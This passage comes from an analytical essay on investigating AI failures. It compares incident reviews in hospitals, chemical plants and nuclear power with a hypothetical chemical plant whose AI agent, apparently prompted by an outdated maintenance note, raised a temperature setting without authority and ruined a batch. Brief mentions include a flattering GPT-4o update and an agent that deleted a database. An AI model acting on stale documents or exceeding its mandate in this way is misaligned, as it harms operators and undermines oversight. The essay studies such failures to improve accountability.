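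The litigation risk may be smaller than lawyers assume. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits reach the exchange of documents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other side obtains the plant's candid review, and that this would add €400,000 to a settlement. The expected cost is €40,000, so the review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another €780,000 loss by a little over five percentage points. If a worker were badly injured and a lawsuit were nearly certain, the expected legal cost could be far higher, but so would the harm if someone else were injured because nobody had written down the repair.

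Defenders of privilege are therefore right that investigators and witnesses need some protection, but their case for making that protection depend on whether a lawyer ran the investigation is weaker.

### Protection for safety inquiries

In aviation and medicine, the legal protection an inquiry receives depends on its purpose. International rules make prevention the only objective of an air accident investigation and restrict the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The investigators' separate factual reports are admissible, so a bereaved family can use the flight data but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

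American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005. They can send their analysis of an incident to a registered patient safety organisation, and federal law then generally keeps it out of court, though the patient's medical records stay available. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has worked since 2023 under "safe space" rules that prohibit it from disclosing what witnesses tell it, with limited exceptions such as a High Court order.

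No equivalent protection seems to exist for AI incidents as such. The hospital's protection may cover an AI system's mistake there, but it would not cover the same mistake in a factory. California exempts AI developers' incident reports to the state from public-records requests, and under NIS2, the EU cybersecurity law, reporting an incident does not by itself increase a company's liability. Neither rule stops an opponent in court from demanding the company's internal review.

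Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for cyberattacks that would also suit AI incidents. Companies would get broad protection for their response to an incident, whoever commissioned it, but would have to disclose standard facts that victims and regulators could use. The disclosure requirement is essential because without it a company could hide a known danger by calling its records a safety inquiry. Until legislators adopt such a compromise, a company can only approximate it by separating the standard facts from the rest of its response in its own paperwork.

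### A procedure for keeping the documents consistent

The plant could proceed as follows:

1. **Agree one factual timeline.** It gives a record for every entry and says nothing about causes. Everyone who writes to an insurer, regulator or customer takes their facts from it, and each version has a number. The plant should assume that an opponent will eventually read it.
2. **Keep the analysis separate.** Engineers write the root-cause review, and lawyers write their own advice on liability and insurance cover. If lawyers insist on commissioning the review, the plant should first get their agreement that the engineers will receive the findings and recommendations in writing. Managers record why they reject any recommendation, which is easier to defend later than silence.
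3. **Mark how certain each statement is.** A statement keeps the same label in every document, even where one reader needs less detail than another.
4. **Check each filing against the questions on the form.** Comparing documents for contradictions is not enough, since Cruise's first report could have passed that test. Someone has to ask which entries in the timeline answer the question and are missing from the answer.
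5. **Correct earlier filings.** The plant keeps a list of who received which version. When an entry changes, it tells everyone who relied on the old one.
6. **Name one person who checks that the documents agree.** That person sees the original records and can stop a filing.

At the plant, the labels might look like this three weeks after the incident:

| Statement | Status | To the insurer | To the regulator | In the review |
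|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account raised the setting at 02:10 | Confirmed by the control log | Include | Include | Include |
| The old maintenance note prompted the change | Probable: 6 raises in 200 replays with the note, none in 200 without it | "Cause under investigation", with the provisional finding if asked | Include as provisional | Include with the replay results |
| The night operator had read the same note | One witness | Answer if asked | Include if the form asks about safeguards | Include without his name |
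| The agent could not check whether a note had expired | Awaiting the provider's reply | Leave out unless asked | List as an open question | List as an open question |

Now suppose the provider's log shows a second, smaller temperature change at 02:25, which the plant had missed. The plant has already told its insurer and the authority that there was one change. It should write to both the day it receives the log: "Our report of 5 June described one change to the temperature setting, at 02:10. A log we received on 19 June shows a second at 02:25. We do not yet know why the agent made it." The insurer may ask awkward questions about the second change, but they will be more awkward if its own investigator finds the log first.

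Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer both approve every report, and that Cruise file amendments as it learned new facts. Two approvers make sense because the engineer knows what happened and the lawyer knows what the form requires. But Cruise's first report already had several reviewers, so the plant should make one of the two accountable for the report. That person should not be the director who gave the agent control at night or the manager responsible for getting the insurance claim paid.

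## Whether reviews are done in hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear power

Approving reports carefully does little good if nobody noticed the failure or opened a review. Hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have investigated their own failures for decades, mostly because a law or a regulator requires it. In all three, the useful questions are whether staff notice incidents, whether anyone investigates them, and whether the findings change anything. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have collected figures on what hospitals do, but most of what is known about chemical plants comes from disasters, and for nuclear power there are detailed rules and one well-documented lapse.

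### What happens after a hospital harms a patient

A hospital's incident reports leave out any harm the hospital failed to notice, so the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) started from patients' medical records. Its reviewers examined a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, and later asked the hospitals what they had done about each one. HHS OIG published the results in 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table uses the figures in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

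| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Hospitals answered questions about the event | 266 |
| The event was in the hospital's incident or surveillance system | 94 |
| HHS OIG had enough information to tell what happened next | 48 |
| The hospital investigated | 17 of the 48 |
| The hospital changed something | 11 of the 48 |

Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had missed another 16%. If hospitals handled the 46 recorded events with too little information as they handled the other 48, they investigated about one harm event in eight and made changes after about one in twelve.

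Some of the hospitals' reasons for not investigating were sound. Staff said that the harm was a known complication, that nobody could have prevented it, or that they had found and fixed the cause at once. But *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo from HHS OIG, puts the share of preventable harm at 43%, more than three times the share that hospitals investigated. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, so they weren't just saving their effort for the worst cases. In 46% of the missed events, staff had not regarded what happened as harm.

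Hospitals also failed to file most of the required external reports. Of the 94 events they had recorded, they should have reported 15 to a federal infection-tracking system or a state authority, but reported 5. Because the sample is small, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Hospitals reported only one of the eight events that should have gone to states, and two of the seven they didn't report had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had misjudged the criteria. One didn't report an infection because its staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, although it had developed more than three days after admission.

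Hospitals have become better at noticing harm to patients. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the share of harm that hospitals recorded at 14%. That share is now between 35% and 51%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

More reports don't necessarily lead to more reviews, however. GAO's *VA Health Care* (2015), by the auditors of the US Congress, found that hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed 18% fewer root-cause analyses in 2014 than in 2010, while reports of adverse events rose by 7%. The number of analyses per report therefore fell by about 23%. Officials didn't know why, or how many hospitals were using other kinds of review instead. A VA team later blamed high turnover among patient safety managers and a decline in the safety culture. The department requires each facility to complete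 at least eight safety analyses a year, according to VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration’s Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023), but these can include assessments of risks that have not yet caused an incident.

### What hospital reviews recommend

Most hospital reviews recommend weaker corrective actions, which depend on people remembering to do the right thing. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers all 302 root-cause analyses that one large American teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. The review teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. They could close a case by finding that care had met the standard and no action was needed.

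Kellogg and colleagues sorted 499 proposed solutions by type. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but the percentages fit 499.) Training made up 20%, changes to a process another 20%, and reminders of an existing policy 15%. Changes to the physical environment and to computer systems made up about 5% each. Of the 302 analyses, 25 concerned objects left in patients. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team decided the policy for counting sponges was effective, blamed human error and proposed explaining the policy to staff again.

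Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events recurred because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but there were too few events for their data to confirm it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and left an object inside the patient in roughly three of them. Even if better reviews had halved that rate midway through the eight years, the drop would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

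More recent reviews look much the same. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services in 2022 and 2023. Reports averaged 21.5 pages, yet 70 (23%) listed no contributing factor, 42 made no recommendation and 29 did neither. Another 32 attributed the incident only to the people involved. The researchers rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak, and only one investigation in five had a strong recommendation.

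In almost all of these reports, the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, meaning they had looked beyond individuals to the organisation and its equipment, but readers can't rely on that label. The sample left out Queensland reports under legal protection and Victorian reports that officials considered of high public interest, and nobody knows whether those were better or worse.

England's National Health Service replaced root-cause analysis with a framework that lets hospitals choose more freely which incidents to investigate and calls for a wider analysis of those they choose. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared reports from before and after the change at one mental health trust. They scored seven of the 28 older reports, chosen at random, and all seven newer ones from 0 to 2 on each of eight qualities, such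 as avoiding blame and involving the family.

The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73, and the number of recommendations rose from 57 to about 135, or from 8 to 19 per report. But most recommendations still fell into the weakest category, administrative controls. The share that reinforced an existing policy or standard rose from 16% to 19%, while the share that changed the physical environment fell from 4% to zero. The comparison covers only seven reports of each kind at one trust, which is a small basis for any conclusion. Still, it suggests that investigators at a plant that adopts a more thorough method such as CAST could describe the system very well and still recommend reminding staff of existing rules.

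### Whether hospital reviews reduce harm

Two reviews of the research appear to contradict each other. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020) covered 21 studies published by the end of 2018. Only two showed, to some extent, that root-cause analysis had made patients safer, and ten identified its recommendations as the main weakness. Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti reviewed ten studies at VA hospitals, all of which reported improvements, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022).

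The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. The VA studies looked at what happened after hospitals acted on a recommendation, so they excluded every root-cause analysis whose recommendations nobody carried out. They were also retrospective, used different measures of success, and may be the ones that somebody thought worth publishing. Together, the two reviews suggest that a good fix helps, but that many root-cause analyses never lead to one.

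*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* reports a survey of health workers in Australia and elsewhere. The vast majority disagreed that recommendations from reviews were reliably implemented or led to real improvements. These are opinions, but they come from people who would see the changes. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of how hospitals choose their recommendations, adds that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a recommendation worked. A hospital can therefore record an action as complete without finding out whether it made any difference.

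Bowditch and colleagues describe pressures on investigators before they write anything. In earlier research they cite, investigators felt they had to produce a coherent story even when witnesses disagreed, and some doubted that anyone would implement their recommendations. Managers short of money find it hard to support an expensive repair, so an investigator who expects a refusal may recommend training instead and leave the engineering change out of the report.

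### Chemical plants

OSHA's process-safety rule, which applies to actual and potential catastrophic releases, sets these terms for an investigation:

- The investigation must begin within 48 hours.
- The team must include someone who knows the process.
- The report must give the contributing factors and any recommendations.
- The company must promptly resolve the findings, document what it did, and keep the report for five years.

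If the plant with the AI agent were in the United States, the ruined batch might not trigger this duty, because the limits in the control software protected the vessel. Even if it did, the plant could restart the line after 30 hours and begin its investigation afterwards. The rule also doesn't require the company to find root causes.

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the danger such plants pose to their neighbours, adopted a rule to fill that gap. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, the rule required root-cause analyses and outside audits at facilities that had reported accidents. The root-cause provisions were to apply from 10 May 2027 (Beveridge & Diamond, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*).

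The root-cause duty in EPA's 2024 rule may never apply. In February 2026 the agency proposed amending the rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). EPA says the proposal would rescind or modify most of the accident-prevention changes. A court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold while the agency decides, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026). In August Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026) that it expected a final version before the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The root-cause duty has not yet taken effect, so nobody can say whether it would improve investigations.

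Nobody seems to have followed a sample of chemical incidents from discovery to repair, as HHS OIG did for hospitals. Much of what is known comes from accidents like the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Refineries come under the same OSHA rule as chemical plants. During a start-up, operators overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped through the open stack of a drum meant to collect such overflows. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, found that the drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. BP had investigated only some of these releases and kept the drum in use.

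The repairs after the explosion also fell short. BP had agreed with OSHA in 2005 to correct hazards at the refinery. When inspectors returned in 2009, they issued 270 notices for hazards they said BP had failed to correct, and OSHA proposed fines of $87.4 million, including penalties for new violations. BP contested the findings but in 2010 agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards. By then the refinery had been through one of the most thorough accident investigations in the industry's history, so a lack of knowledge probably does not explain the incomplete repairs.

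The Texas City refinery explosion shows how warnings and repairs can fail, but not how often they do. Investigators study a refinery closely because it has exploded, and they don't give the same attention to plants where early reviews prevented an explosion.

Sphera, which sells process safety software, surveyed 300 senior safety professionals in six countries in 2025, at companies with a turnover above $500 million, but the published results don't include how many incidents the companies investigated. IT Brief UK's *AI adoption in process safety rising but impact on incidents lags* (2025) reports that the share who were "very confident" in their company's ability to reduce its exposure to major accidents fell from 35% to 27% in a year, and that 9% had no confidence. Sphera benefits if companies feel they need better tools, and a drop of eight points is only a little more than chance could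 produce between two random samples of 300. The survey also found that 42% of respondents were using AI or planned to, and that a third of organisations lacked the expertise to use it well.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and run a separate corrective-action programme for almost everything that goes wrong. NRC rules require both.

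| | Licensee event report | Corrective-action programme |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Listed events, such as a shutdown that the reactor's operating limits require | Anything that staff think is wrong, however minor |
| How many at one station | Usually a few a year | Typically thousands of entries a year |
| Deadline | 60 days from discovery | The station's own, according to importance |
| What it covers on causes | The cause of each failure or error, if known, and earlier similar events | Nothing beyond the repair for minor faults, a full root-cause evaluation for the most serious |
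| Who reads it | The NRC and the public | Station staff, with NRC inspectors checking a sample |

The filed report includes more about causes than most of the AI laws require, but the programme is more useful for learning because staff can use it before any harm occurs. If an AI agent at a nuclear station raised a setting at 02:10 and an operator restored it at 02:15, the operator would be expected to enter the event in the programme that night. Someone would then have to decide how important the event was, and the outcome would depend heavily on that decision.

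Staff at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio repeatedly got this decision wrong. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure there. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

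Staff had noticed the signs for years. Acid deposits remained on the lid after successive refuelling shutdowns, and rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, which staff had to change far more often than usual. Employees recorded these problems in the corrective-action programme, but the station attributed the deposits to a familiar, less dangerous leak higher up. It treated each symptom separately, cleaning the air coolers and replacing the filters, and nobody put the entries together to work out where the rust was coming from.

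The filed reports failed as well. In 2001 the NRC asked operators about cracks of this kind, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let the reactor run into February 2002. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information and agreed to penalties of $28 million, on top of a $5.45 million NRC fine. The reactor stayed shut for two years. An NRC task force criticised the agency because its staff had also failed to follow up what the industry already knew about such leaks.

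Davis-Besse doesn't prove that the programmes are generally poor. Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States have become much rarer since the 1980s, as they should if the programmes work. But operators also improved training and equipment and began inspecting one another over the same period, so it is hard to say how much cause evaluations contributed.

### Which conditions go with better reviews

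Researchers and regulators keep recommending much the same conditions for good reviews. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Condition | Evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report or investigate | Compulsory systems receive reports that voluntary ones miss, but hospitals filed only 5 of 15 required reports | Comparison for the number of reports, little for their quality |
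| Independent, trained investigators | Human factors experts find 15 to 16 contributing factors per aviation incident; Australian hospital reviews had a median of 2 | Loose comparison between industries |
| Protected reporting | Witnesses and lawyers say that people speak more freely | Mostly assertion |
| Inspection of follow-up | Inspectors found uncorrected hazards at Texas City | Individual cases |
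| A wider method of analysis | Higher scores for seven English reports, with similar recommendations | Small comparison of reports, not of harm |

Bowditch and colleagues recommend independent, professional investigators, and point to aviation and England's national health investigation body as models. They did not test whether independence improves a review, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The aviation figures in the table don't establish the benefit either, because they come from different accidents and methods, and a longer list of factors isn't necessarily better.

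It is especially hard to test whether legal protection makes reviews more candid or leads to better repairs, because researchers can't see the protected reviews. HHS OIG could not count the events that hospitals had sent to patient safety organisations because federal law keeps that information confidential. Legislators who want to protect AI incident reviews could avoid this problem by letting approved researchers read them.

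Inspecting follow-up addresses the weakness shared by all three industries, but inspectors can miss the same signs as the staff, as they did at Davis-Besse. These inspections also require a regulator willing to do them. HHS OIG asked the agency that runs Medicare to have hospital inspectors prioritize the rule that holds hospitals accountable for patient harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in November 2025.

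A company can find out where its own reviews break down without waiting for an inspector. HHS OIG's method works because it starts from a record that exists whether or not anyone reports a problem. The plant with the AI agent has such records in its control log, which includes every time an operator reversed one of the agent's changes, and in the messages telling the agent to ignore a document. Suppose these show 40 corrections in three months, of which staff reported three and the plant investigated one. A better review template would do little for this plant, because 37 of the 40 corrections were never reported to anyone who could open a review.

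## Whether companies investigate their AI failures

Measuring how often companies investigate their AI failures requires a list of known failures and a count of how many led to a completed review. HHS OIG had both for American hospitals, and its figures imply that hospitals investigated about one harm event in eight. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for AI. The main surveys and record studies don't give one for manufacturing, energy, transport or health care either, so managers at the chemical plant can't look up how often similar plants review what their agents do.

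### What a proper count would require

As in the hospital study, the list of failures can't come only from incident reports. For agents in factories, researchers could use control logs to randomly sample the times when staff reversed an agent's change, or when a line stopped soon after one, and ask each plant for its review. A reasonable minimum for a completed review would be a document that explains why the failure happened, sets at least one corrective action and records whether anyone carried it out. The researchers would also have to allow time, perhaps six months, for plants to finish their reviews.

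The sample does not need to be large. If researchers took 200 failures from 200 different plants and found 60 completed reviews, the estimated review rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. That would be enough to show that most failures were not reviewed.

Existing lists of AI failures are long, but most of their entries come from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined these two with a third public database and removed duplicates and hazards, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

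The plant's ruined batch would appear in these databases only if a journalist heard about it or someone submitted a report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that general-purpose databases with voluntary participation under-report failures in critical infrastructure. Insurers' claims records don't make up for this, because clerks file many AI losses under older headings. When a failure does reach a public database, the entry rarely shows whether the company completed a review.

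### What the surveys asked

Three organisations have asked companies how well they handle AI failures. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled European professionals in February 2026. Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) describes a wider cybersecurity survey that ISACA also published. BSI, Britain's national standards body, reported one poll in *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), and its *Human by Design* (2026) gives two results from a later study. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) has the largest sample. The polling company Censuswide collected those answers in September, according to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026).

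| Survey | Who answered | Findings | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, February 2026 | 681 European professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields | 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, and 11% were completely confident; 59% did not know how quickly it could halt an AI system | Confidence and knowledge |
| ISACA's cybersecurity survey, described by Mascellino in September 2026 | IT and cybersecurity professionals | 71% of organisations had run no AI incident exercise; 3% had mature written procedures | Preparation |
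| BSI, August 2025 | More than 850 business leaders in seven countries | 29% had a process for managing AI incidents; 32% had one for logging problems | Existence of a process |
| BSI, 2026 | Organisations | 75% had had an AI failure in the past year; 38% had an AI governance programme | Experience of failure |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year; 40% of those reported a change to AI governance policy | Escalation and policy changes |

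A record of completed reviews is better evidence than confidence. The plant's managers were confident in their agent after its three-month trial because nobody had told them how often the day engineers corrected it. Someone who has tried to reconstruct an agent's decision may also be less confident than a colleague who hasn't.

In ISACA's survey, 59% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt a system, but that doesn't mean 59% of organisations would be slow to do it. At the plant, the night shift might be able to disconnect the agent in seconds, while a privacy officer answering the survey would have no idea how long it takes. The privacy officer's lack of knowledge is still a weakness if they have a role in the emergency plan.

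The exercises in the later ISACA survey would cover security scenarios, such as leaks of sensitive data, AI-assisted fraud and staff misusing generative AI. A plant that holds monthly drills in running its reactor by hand could still answer that it had held no AI incident exercise. Companies that have not rehearsed can still investigate a failure well, though they are more likely to lose evidence in the first hours.

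Having a formal process is a closer measure of whether companies investigate their AI failures, but companies with one may not use it, and companies without one may investigate anyway. BSI's poll result, that 29% of companies have a process, is therefore compatible with both high and low rates of investigation. Suppose 100 companies have one AI failure each, and 29 of them have a process. If those 29 review 90% of their failures and the other 71 review half, the overall rate is about 62%. If the shares are 30% and 5%, it is about 12%.

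It is also unclear whether processes for managing incidents have become more common. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, writes that fewer than half of the businesses in BSI's 2026 study had a formal one, which could be a large increase from 29% or no increase.

IBM's survey comes closest to covering what companies did after a failure. Its two figures together imply that about 32% of all the executives reported both an incident that reached top management and a change in governance policy. But a company can make a good repair without changing its policy. The best repair at the plant, a control-software limit tied to each batch's recipe, would probably leave the company's AI policy unchanged. A company can also rewrite its policy after a failure without finding out what caused it. The 40% could therefore be higher or lower than the share that completed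 a review.

The survey also defined incidents broadly, including agent failures, wrong decisions, exposed data and security breaches. Some of these call for very different investigations. A company might review every data breach because of privacy law but never review a bad decision by an agent.

All three organisations benefit if companies feel unprepared. BSI certifies companies against a standard for managing AI, and IBM sells AI governance software. Mascellino notes that when the cybersecurity survey came out, ISACA's chief strategist recommended a maturity model from an institute that ISACA owns. This commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, and the organisations are open about who they polled, but it may help explain why they asked about programmes, policies and exercises. None of them seems to have published how many of last year's AI failures led to a completed review.

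### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Their filings can be used as a check that doesn't rely on how confident people feel.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's filings for the following 12 months and sorted the incidents by the most specific disclosure they found:

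| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no disclosures it had missed.

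The result is a solid measure of whether companies disclose AI failures, but it is little evidence of whether they review them. The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and about $478 million connected with Cruise. If the chemical plant belonged to a listed group with annual profits of €500 million, its €780,000 loss would be less than 0.2% of those profits. The group could review the failure very well and still have no reason to mention it to investors.

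Chincholikar and Chawla found an incident or its legal consequences in company filings for 2 of 42 severe cases and 4 of 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, they had little chance of detecting a real difference, so we don't know whether companies disclose the most harmful incidents more often.

Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar figure with a larger sample. Of 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from before and after the event, the companies reported 33 (1.7%). In another 23 cases, the company revised its description of a risk to include something specific to the incident, such as the product involved. Far more often, companies left the passage unchanged or reworded it in general terms.

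This confirmation is only partly independent, because both studies use the AI Incident Database and the same large technology companies dominate both samples. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents in the smaller study. In the larger study, Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to label the incidents and filings. A person who checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from the filings agreed with nearly all the labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the low figure.

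Companies sometimes act on failures that they barely mention to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues list several that made changes after pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after the 2023 crash, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Investors who read only the filings could easily underestimate how much companies had repaired. They also could not tell whether a repair came from a root-cause review or was a hurried attempt to satisfy a regulator.

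### How often incident databases give a cause

Nobody seems to have counted how many entries in the public databases include an established cause. The AI Incident Database has a classification for technical causes, such as biased training data, which lets editors mark each cause as "known" or "potential". But Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's classifications to all of its incidents. Editors work from public information, so a "potential" cause is an informed guess by someone who has not seen the logs. Ezell and colleagues say such databases contain mostly high-level information, which is good for spotting trends.

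Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer responds publicly to an incident, hoping that companies would explain what had happened and why. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that, as of March 2025, 48 of 962 incidents (5%) had at least one report marked as a response, but most of those reports did not contain a response from a developer or deployer. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the 21 marked reports described how parents, the school, legislators and others had reacted.

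Other responses were quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, which often blamed a customer or supplier. When a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adjust the model. An adjustment might have contributed to the errors, but a proper review would have to establish whether this hospital had made one and whether it caused them.

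Richards and colleagues found only five reports in which a developer or deployer had volunteered an official response. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a security company's report on a robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

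OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update, Anthropic's replays of Claude's attacks and Railway's explanation of the deleted database all came out after March 2025, and each explains much more than those five responses did. But these technology companies were writing about products they sell, and their customers had already noticed most of the failures or would have heard about them, so the companies had more reason than most to publish explanations.

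Some transport accidents are an exception, because public authorities investigate them and publish the findings. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae used the official reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most incidents in the database have no such reports. When a report exists, it is evidence that a regulator investigated the failure, but the company's own review may have been much weaker.

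### Inside one company's incident records

Microsoft's internal records of AI failures are much more detailed than any public database. They include engineers' discussions, the causes they found and the steps they took to restore service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on these records to examine failures in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024.

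People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, and automatic monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

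A company can't investigate a failure it hasn't noticed. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but it may not detect that a model has given a bad answer. When the plant's agent decided to raise the temperature, the provider's servers would have recorded a successful request. Only someone who knew the recipe for that batch could tell that the setting was wrong.

The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it does not measure how many went unnoticed. Microsoft's monitoring has probably also changed since early 2024. Most of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely were unlike the plant's. Slow or degraded service accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%, while 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters.

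Engineers traced 21.5% of these severe incidents to bugs in code, but they ended only 7.6% of the incidents by fixing code. More often they improvised a workaround (22.4%) or went back to an earlier version (15.2%), and in 19.7% of cases the service recovered by itself. Restoring service first is sensible, and engineers may have fixed the code later. But a company that stops investigating once service is restored may leave the fault in place.

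The causes in these records are also less fundamental than those a good root-cause review would find. Chen and colleagues attribute 12.7% of the severe incidents to operation errors, such as using expired credentials. The published categories do not show why the credentials had expired without a warning, though the records themselves may in some cases.

For their detailed analysis, the researchers selected only severe incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis. Dividing the number of those incidents by the total number of severe incidents would have given the share with a documented cause, which is close to the missing rate. The researchers did not publish that share, and company policy kept the numbers of incidents confidential.

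### Whether good reviews stay private

Many companies may investigate their AI failures well but not publish the results. Lawyers often discourage companies from circulating written findings, and the reports that the EU AI Act requires go to authorities, not to the public. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the documentation and access they need to diagnose their own systems. Microsoft evidently kept detailed records of causes for years, and outsiders know about them partly because the study's two lead researchers were interns there.

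Private reviews could be common without changing what appears in filings and public databases, so studies of those records are not evidence that such reviews are rare. Surveys are a better test because respondents can know about reviews that their employers never publish. ISACA's respondents included auditors and security staff, some of whom would probably take part in a serious investigation. Fewer than half of the respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI failure, which would be surprising if good private reviews were routine. This is only moderate evidence against private reviews, since an auditor may not hear about a review that engineers carried out.

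Microsoft is also not representative of most users of AI. A large cloud company employs engineers to respond to failures at any hour, and can lose customers quickly when its services stop. A chemical plant with its first AI agent may have experienced accident investigators but nobody who has replayed a model's decision. The largest developers and cloud companies probably review many of their severe failures. The surveys suggest that the businesses using their products are poorly prepared, but there is little other evidence either way.

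Each year, companies could publish how many serious AI failures they had and how many of those led to a completed review within, say, six months. This would show how often they investigate without releasing the reviews themselves. Without outside checks, though, a company that recorded few of its failures could look more diligent than one that recorded most of them. A company that recorded 10 failures and reviewed 8 would report a rate of 80%, while one that recorded 100 and reviewed 40 would report 40%, despite having investigated five times as many. An auditor would therefore have to check the activity logs for unrecorded failures. The auditor would also have to read a sample of the reviews, since nearly a quarter of the Australian hospital investigations listed no contributing factor.
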